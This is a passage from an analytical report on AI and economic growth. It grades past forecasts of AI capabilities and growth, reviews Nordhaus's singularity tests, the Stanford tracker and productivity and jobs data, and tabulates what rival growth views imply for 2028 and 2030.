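Growth expectations are also hard to infer from interest rates because saving depends on what people expect to be able to buy, as well as how much. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If people expected AI to produce a treatment that added twenty healthy years to life, they might save more now to have more money in 2040, however rich they already expected to be. Andrews and Farboodi list growth through new goods as one case in which investors could expect an acceleration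 without real yields rising.

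## How earlier forecasts have fared

Many AI forecasts that named a date have now reached it. Almost all of them concern what AI can do or how much money AI companies make. Few concern economic growth, and the forecasts of 30% growth have not yet reached their deadlines.

### Todd's scoring of forecasts about AI's abilities

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. The forecasts came from superforecasters, AI experts, the general public, the heads of AI companies and Todd himself. Nearly everyone underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

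| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
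| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 published AI researchers predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at only 7%. By October 2026 AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

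Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the new trend and the slower earlier one. He also misjudged small gains on benchmarks. A rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a modest early gain may come shortly before a very large one.

The table probably makes forecasters look worse than they were. One fast trend pushed up most of these numbers, so anyone who underestimated it missed several questions at once. Todd also chose the examples and graded his own forecasts. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given. The other two forecasts were much too low. His median forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high.

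A different group did well on FrontierMath, one of the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey whose median respondent expected a score of 40% at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs. They expected 88%, and the result was 81%. So people did underestimate AI in this period, but how much depended heavily on the question and on who answered it.

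Company leaders' forecasts look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the "loudest" public predictions. By August, five had come due. The only one to come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's prediction that it would write 90% of code.

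The two verdicts differ partly because they treat lateness differently. Todd found that what company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18. If AI does what was forecast after 15 months instead of six, Todd counts the forecast as a little early, while the ledger counts it as wrong. The ledger also selects the boldest claims, which are the most likely to fail.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and panel

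From June to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast dangers to humanity and nearer-term events in AI, energy, weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

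Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Experts expected AI to win a mathematical olympiad gold medal in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, and it reached that standard in 2025. Longterm Wiki says superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that occurred, and experts 24.6%.

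Those averages favour optimists because they leave out advances that did not occur. Suppose two of ten advances happen. A forecaster who gave all ten a 20% chance has the overall rate right, but looks worse by this measure than one who gave all ten a 50% chance. The averages are good evidence that the advances surprised superforecasters more than experts, but weaker evidence that experts forecast AI better in general.

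Since June 2025 the institute has also run a continuing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters mainly as people who ranked in the most accurate 2% in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They earned the title on geopolitical questions, where assuming that little will change is often a good strategy, and that habit may have made their AI forecasts less accurate.

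LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, which covers a survey from April and May 2026, reports that the panel's experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

Forecasters have not always expected too little from AI. Open Philanthropy (2023) reports that a review of 64 Metaculus questions in 2021 found weak and inconclusive signs that people expected faster progress than occurred. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 352 AI researchers' answers to a 2016 survey and judged them "just right" overall. Adjusting today's forecasts on the assumption that AI will always beat them would therefore be risky.

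Forecasters have also been overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On a question about AI's rank in a programming contest, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half could be right.

### The milestones of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It is easier to check than most scenarios because it includes many numbers, some of them economic.

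| Milestone for 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| The leading AI company earns $38 billion a year by September | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd |
| The world's active AI computing equipment costs $1 trillion | Five US companies' capital spending for 2024–26 comes to about $1.4 trillion, not all of it for AI |
| The stock market rises 30% during the year | Due at the end of December |
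| The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil | Depends on what counts as turmoil |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that AI progress overall was about 65% as fast as they had predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, an advance predicted to take 13 months would take about 20. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation about four months later than predicted.

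Averaging individual predictions instead of categories raises the 65% grade to between 75% and 84%. In August, with more data, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. These are the forecasters' own grades. Naam thinks the gap between the scenario and real work at AI companies is growing.

The team's dates have also moved. At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers was late 2029. By April 2026 it was mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and by August it was November 2027.

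The latest change followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from it that AI now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Even under their most aggressive model, which was less than three months old, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. They all now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

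Revising a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, but it leaves several versions to grade. The original scenario used the year its authors considered most likely, though their median dates were later. If AI has not taken over AI research by the end of 2027, the scenario will have failed even though the forecasts they held in 2025 will not have.

None of the milestones for 2026 is a figure for GDP growth, and revenue is a poor substitute. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, which is about 0.3% of US output, so even a forecast that was off by half would have been wrong about only a tiny part of the economy.

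### Forecasts of economic growth

Growth has so far been close to what cautious forecasters expected. Wall Street economists expect the US economy to have grown by 2.6% in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*. The average from 2000 to 2024 was 2.4%. The Conference Board, a business research group, forecasts an average of 1.9% for 2025 to 2039, according to Axios' *The U.S. economy is slowing, but AI might stem the tide* (2025). One year of growth cannot show whether that 15-year forecast is right.

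Early forecasts of a productivity boom are hard to judge. Korinek and colleagues list several from 2023 and 2024, including Goldman Sachs' 1.5 percentage points a year and similar figures from the consultancy McKinsey. Goldman Sachs' figure applies once adoption is widespread, so it has no fixed starting date and cannot yet have failed. A boost of that size on top of growth between 1.9% and 2.4% would bring total growth to between 3.4% and 3.9%. With growth at 2.6%, the boost has probably not arrived yet, unless something else is holding growth back by at least 0.8 points.

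Some of the 2.6% comes from building data centres rather than from using AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the centre ever makes anyone more productive. Strong growth during an investment boom is therefore weak evidence that forecasts of higher productivity are coming true.

One forecast will soon get a clearer test. According to The Tribune, Musk wrote on X in September 2026 that AI would roughly double US growth in 2027, from 2% to 4%, "maybe even more".

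| Forecaster | US growth in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Wall Street firms | 1.9% to 2.5% |
| Vanguard | 3% |
| Elon Musk | 4% or more |

The investment company Vanguard (2026) also bases its higher forecast on AI. The first official figure for the whole of 2027 will come out in early 2028. A single quarter's figure will not be enough to judge the forecast, because growth can differ by several percentage points between quarters of the same year.

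Musk's guess includes both a growth rate and a cause, but growth could reach 4% because companies spend even more on data centres, without AI making other businesses more productive. The word "double" is also ambiguous, because growth in 2026 looks closer to 2.6% than 2%, and doubling 2.6% would give 5.2%. Wall Street's forecasts could also be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. The banks expect AI investment to slow only gently, and Bank of America's economists warn that a collapse would raise the risk of a recession.

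Even a clear result would be weak evidence about explosive growth. If growth is 4%, Musk's forecast will have been more accurate than the professionals', but 4% is still far below 30%. Growth of 2% would be only slight evidence against forecasts of an explosion in the 2030s.

### The dates of Vinge and Kurzweil

Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts can't be fully judged yet because their main dates have not passed. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, so the first half of that forecast was right. Kurzweil forecast human-level AI for 2029 and the singularity for 2045.

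Whether Vinge's predictions count as correct depends on how their terms are defined. His essay also predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. Someone who thinks today's methods will lead there could count that as correct, but someone who requires a working system would not. His main prediction has arguably come true already if being superhuman at mathematics is enough, but if AI must be better than people at every intellectual task, the prediction has about four years left to come true.

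Kurzweil's 2029 prediction now looks less extreme than it did in 2005. Lifland and colleagues each give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028. But they are among the most aggressive forecasters, and agreement with them doesn't make his prediction right. His 2045 prediction is harder to grade because it describes change so fast that it ruptures history, and people may never agree on whether that has happened.

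Older predictions about AI often set dates that were much too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would do any human work by 1985, and Moravec's 1988 claim that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to be world chess champion by 1968, but that took until 1997.

The archive collects failed predictions, so it cannot show how often such predictions fail. It also marks Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 as falsified, although Good said only that such a machine was more likely than not. One failure cannot refute a forecast that allowed for nearly a 50% chance of failure.

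### From AI's abilities to GDP

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the political writer Hanania distinguishes predicting that AI will improve rapidly from predicting that it will transform the world. He thinks events have clearly supported the first prediction, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. Todd's own record shows the same split. He underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and programming but, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

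People who predicted benchmark scores correctly have shown that they understand how AI improves, which should count in their favour on questions such as when AI will be able to do most research. Forecasting growth also requires judging how quickly businesses will adopt AI and how much slow tasks will hold back output, and predicting benchmark scores gives no practice at either. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the typical economist would have raised their growth forecast for 2025–29 by less than one percentage point even if they had been certain of rapid AI progress.

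Normal growth does not prove the sceptics right either, because several explosive models also predict it at this stage. In the simple growth equation with r = 2 and a starting rate of 2%, growth is only 2.5% after ten years, yet output becomes infinite 40 years later. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, paths that end in explosion and paths that end in stagnation look the same for 75 years.

Some models do make predictions for the present, and those predictions have been less accurate. Roodman's curve already implies growth far above the actual rate, and the default run of Epoch AI's GATE model will be off by even more in 2027 if world growth stays near 3%.

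Another normal year is only weak evidence about the other models. Suppose one forecaster gave normal growth in 2026 a 95% chance and another gave it 99%. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the second by only 51 to 49. The result is consistent with the first forecaster's theory but doesn't support it, because both forecasters expected normal growth. The von Foerster equation also predicted well for decades before it failed, so a long run of correct predictions may be little evidence that a model will be right when it predicts something new.

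## Which measurements could tell the views apart

A measurement can separate two theories only if they predict different values for it, and many of the growth forecasts predict much the same thing for the next few years. Some have distant end dates, such as Davidson's estimate of at least a 10% chance that world growth would pass 30% a year by 2100. Growth could pass 30% in any year, but the possibility can't be ruled out until the century ends, and either outcome would be consistent with his estimate.

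Other forecasts depend on a condition that may never hold. Erdil and Besiroglu ask what would happen if AI could do nearly all work, and if it never can, their forecast will remain untested. Partial automation might not settle the dispute either. If AI did 80% of all work and growth stayed at 3%, defenders of explosive growth could say that it requires automating the last 20% too, while economists who stress weak links could say they had expected this.

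The early part of an explosive curve also looks much like steady growth. The table compares steady 2% growth with the earlier hyperbolic example (r = 2), which starts at the same rate and reaches infinity in year 50. Both start with an output of 100.

| Year | Output at steady 2% | Output on the hyperbolic path | Growth rate on the hyperbolic path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 111 | 111 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 122 | 125 | 2.5% |
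| 20 | 149 | 167 | 3.3% |
| 30 | 182 | 250 | 5% |
| 40 | 223 | 500 | 10% |
| 45 | 246 | 1,000 | 20% |

If growth typically varies by about two percentage points from year to year, a ten-year average has a likely error of about 0.6 points. The hyperbolic path averages 2.2% growth in its first decade, 2.9% in its second and 4.1% in its third. Only the third decade would be clearly distinguishable from steady growth, and it ends 20 years before the path reaches infinite output.

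### Nordhaus's tests

Economists can also look for changes that should accompany an acceleration in growth. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021.

In his model, the economy produces output from labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is above 1, businesses spend a growing share of their money on the fast-improving machines. Eventually the economy consists almost entirely of machines making machines, and growth rises without limit. If σ is below 1, ever cheaper computing eventually makes little difference to growth.

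Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, a σ of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10% a year. Growth passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income passes 80%. Growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes.

The model suggests five things to measure, and Nordhaus added a sixth test for gains that official statistics might miss.

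| Measurement | Prediction if a singularity is near | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, but too uncertain to place above or below it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up by about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80% is due only around 2100 |
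| Capital relative to output | Rising faster and faster | Falling slowly since 1960, then nearly flat | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| TFP growth outside information technology | Rising, if statistics miss improvements in computers | No broad rise by 2014 | Negative |

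Growth could also speed up if consumers spent a rising share of their income on goods that were quickly getting cheaper. Nordhaus tested this with data on 89 categories of US consumption since 1929 and found that spending had shifted slightly away from such goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near". In the introduction to the published version, he calls this conclusion tentative and presents the tests as early warning signs.

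His dates come from extending past trends in a straight line, which works badly for anything that accelerates. On the hyperbolic path above, the growth rate rises by half a percentage point in the first ten years. At that pace it would take another 350 years to reach 20%, but on the hyperbolic path it takes another 35.

Capital's share has kept rising. Labour received 53.0% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), so the non-labour share was 47%. If that share grew by 0.47 percentage points a year, the rate Nordhaus used, it would reach 80% in the mid-2090s, close to his original date. But he admitted that economists do not fully understand why the share has risen, and some suspect that housing or measurement errors explain much of the increase.

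The tests also detect an acceleration only after it has reached the national accounts, and one inside a few AI companies would barely move those accounts at first. The negative results were good evidence that no economic acceleration had begun by 2014, but they gave little evidence about what AI would be able to do in 2030.

### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates and extends these tests every month with 12 series of US data. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's six measurements. It dropped σ because timely estimates are hard to produce, and it dropped unrecorded productivity because nobody publishes regular figures for it.

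The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output as a measure because it could rise or fall. The automated economy in the earlier example, growing 30% a year, would have about 70 cents of capital per dollar of output, compared with about $3.40 in the United States today. Nordhaus predicted a rise because he measured capital by what it can do, so a computer that is twice as fast counts as twice as much capital.

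| Evidence of transformation on July 1, 2026 | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information-processing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| None | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share along the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry |

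The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports no decisive evidence of transformation. It rates four series as mild evidence, up from three in May. The added series is the real interest rate, which can rise for many reasons besides AI.

To rate a series, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates where the series would be now if that trend had gone flat in 2010. A reading higher than 80% of the simulated values counts as mild evidence, and one higher than 95% counts as strong. A series can be rated strong just by continuing an old trend, and both series rated strong were already rising before modern AI. The lab chose this rule deliberately because it regards a persistent trend as evidence too. Chance alone would put two or three of the 12 series above neutral. Six are above neutral now, but three of them overlap because they all measure spending on software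 and equipment.

The supply-chain series are more specific to automation than capital's share of the whole economy, which can also rise because profits or rents rise. They measure how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across all the product's suppliers. A share close to 100% along the electronics supply chain would be hard to explain unless machines were making machines with almost no human labour. So far this share is flat or falling slightly, which is good evidence that self-copying factories have not begun to matter.

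### Recent productivity figures

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, reads the productivity data more optimistically. He estimated in February 2026 that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade (Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Official statisticians had just cut their count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Output had grown at a healthy pace, so each worker must have produced more than people had thought. Brynjolfsson argued that companies were moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase", but said it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm this.

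| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour, US nonfarm business |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2025 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to end of 2025 | 2.2% |
| 2025 average compared with 2024 average | 2.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The figures up to 2025 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Brynjolfsson's 2.7% is close to official growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, but well above the official figure for 2025 as a whole. Growth has since slipped to 2.1%, so later quarters have not yet provided the confirmation he wanted. Productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but only at its average pace since 1947. The current business cycle began three years before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't explain all the improvement.

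Revisions add to the uncertainty. The evidence for a surge in 2025 came from a revision, and another revision could weaken it. In March the bureau raised its estimate of 2024 growth by 0.2 points, about three times the yearly gain Acemoglu expects from AI. In November it raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%.

Heavy investment raises output per hour even without better technology. If every worker gets 10% more equipment and capital earns a third of income, output per hour rises by about 3%. Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves out this effect, and the Stanford lab finds no break in TFP growth. The J-curve can also exaggerate a recovery, because measured productivity rebounds by more than the lasting gain.

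Productivity also swings with the business cycle, because employers often keep staff through a weak period and then increase output without hiring. It fell by 1.5% in 2022 and rose by 3.0% in 2024, and AI is unlikely to explain much of either change. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics attributes early job cuts at information and communication companies to overhiring in the pandemic. But these companies kept cutting jobs while their output boomed, which he takes as a sign that AI is contributing a great deal. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the figures for jobs, productivity or inflation. Brown's evidence comes from the industries where AI should show up first, though the boom in demand for data centres would also raise their output.

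Even with perfect data, economists would need years to tell the smaller forecasts apart. If yearly growth varies by two percentage points and they know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI, they would need about seven years of data to detect Goldman Sachs' boost of 1.5 points by the usual statistical standard, and more than 3,000 years to detect Acemoglu's 0.07. A single year of data would be enough to detect 30% growth.

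### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people pay for, so it can miss gains that cost them nothing. If a free AI tutor replaces a $50 lesson, the pupil may learn just as much, but recorded spending on lessons falls by $50. GDP can also miss gains from new products, because statisticians adjust for inflation by comparing a product's price with its earlier price, and a new product has no earlier price. If a $500 drug cures a previously incurable disease, the sale adds at most $500 to GDP, however many healthy years the patient gains.

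If a tenth of what people consume improved by 30% a year and statisticians missed all of the improvement, measured growth would be three percentage points too low. That is more than the recent US growth rate.

Economy-wide explosive growth would be much harder to overlook. If output grew by 30% a year while official figures showed 3%, those figures would cover only a tenth of output after ten years. Statisticians would have to miss most of the country's new houses, vehicles and machines. Erdil and Besiroglu give a 10–33% chance that official statistics would fail to show explosive growth. That seems high, unless most of the growth came from new digital goods.

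Official figures have missed gains before, and Nordhaus gives mobile phones as an example. An undercount therefore changes the trend only if it gets worse. In 2015 Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that an explosion of productivity was already under way in Silicon Valley and that statisticians had no good way to measure it. Nordhaus answered that unrecorded improvements in what businesses buy should show up in what they sell. If statisticians underrate a new chip, a car factory that uses it will seem to make more cars from the same inputs. His sixth test found no such effect across other industries. This answer applies to AI used in factories and offices but not to a free app that people use at home. The Stanford lab plans to fill that gap with its GDP-B project, which estimates how much people benefit from goods, including free ones.

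Physical quantities provide another check, because they can be measured without prices. But Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC, a 1940s computer, so AI could grow enormously without a proportional rise in energy use. Robots and buildings offer less room for such savings. In the Stanford data, growth in electricity generation has picked up slightly but growth in total energy use has not, which looks more like a boom in data centres than in factories.

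### Signs in jobs and research

Jobs may change before GDP does. The Stanford lab also tracks employment at 25,000 US firms, using data from the payroll company ADP. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. For workers of all ages, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and by 2.0% in the least exposed.

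AI may not have caused the decline in young people's jobs. Researchers in Denmark found the same pattern by age whether or not employers encouraged the use of AI, and another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work. The Stanford lab did find that young people's jobs shrank or grew more slowly in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but it saw no clear pattern where they mostly work alongside it. If AI is the cause and its abilities keep spreading, the decline should reach older workers and less exposed occupations.

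AI Frontiers proposes watching wages. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses and electricians keep their advantage, AI is automating only the tasks that Acemoglu considers easy. If pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain, AI is starting to automate harder tasks, as Korinek expects. Wages may not distinguish the two views until late, because in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario they rise slightly before they collapse.

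AI Frontiers suggests checking whether research results begin to grow with computing power instead of the number of researchers. As of May 2026, patents per researcher showed no clear change, and drug approvals took as long as before. AI makes papers and patent applications easier to write, so their number could rise without more discoveries. The share of drugs that pass clinical trials would be harder to inflate.

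### What each view implies for 2028 and 2030

Few forecasters have published figures for these two years, but many of their models imply some. US growth of 2.5% in 2028 would fit most of the views, so the task and research columns may distinguish them sooner. The task figures are not comparable between rows, because Jones and Tonetti count all machines while the others count only AI. Acemoglu's figures assume that businesses adopt AI at a steady pace from 2024. By the end of 2025, people already used AI for 5.7% of work tasks, more than the 4.6% he expected after ten years, though using AI for a task does not always save money.

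| View | Growth | Capital's share of income | Tasks done by machines | Research output | Reading that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's curve | World: 9.4% in 2028, 10.5% in 2030 | No figure | No figure | No figure | World growth still near 3%, as it is now |
| Machines replace workers (GATE with frictions; Korinek and Suh) | No dates: 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, 18% after full automation | Rises steeply as full automation approaches | No dates | Grows with the number of AI workers | AI can do 40% of tasks as cheaply as people for several years, but growth stays below 5% |
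| AI research speeds itself up (Lifland and colleagues; Chan and colleagues) | Possibly still normal in 2028; no agreed figure for 2030 | Little change at first | Nearly all AI research by 2028 | AI progress still speeding up in 2028, perhaps ten times as fast by 2030 | AI does nearly all AI research for two years, but progress is no faster |
| Weak links, slow simulation (Jones and Tonetti) | US income per person: about 2% in both years | Roughly stable | About 83% in both years, up from 81% in 2023 | Close to its old trend | Machines take over 5% or more of the remaining human tasks each year, or growth stays above 4% |
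| Small gains (Acemoglu) | Less than 0.1 points above trend in both years | Little change because of AI | AI used profitably on about 2% of the economy's work by 2028 and 3% by 2030 | No breakthroughs with large economic effects | AI cuts costs on well over 5% of the economy's work by 2030 |
| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Close to trend in both years | Little change | Far fewer than AI could do | Quicker methods, but trials and approvals as slow as before | Hospitals and courts reorganise around AI by 2030 |
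| Anthropic's extreme scenario (not a prediction) | US: 15% in the year to January 2030, after a steep rise through 2028 | Up 15 points by 2030 | 30% done with AI by 2030 | Stock of ideas 0.6% larger by 2030 | Growth below 5% in 2029 |
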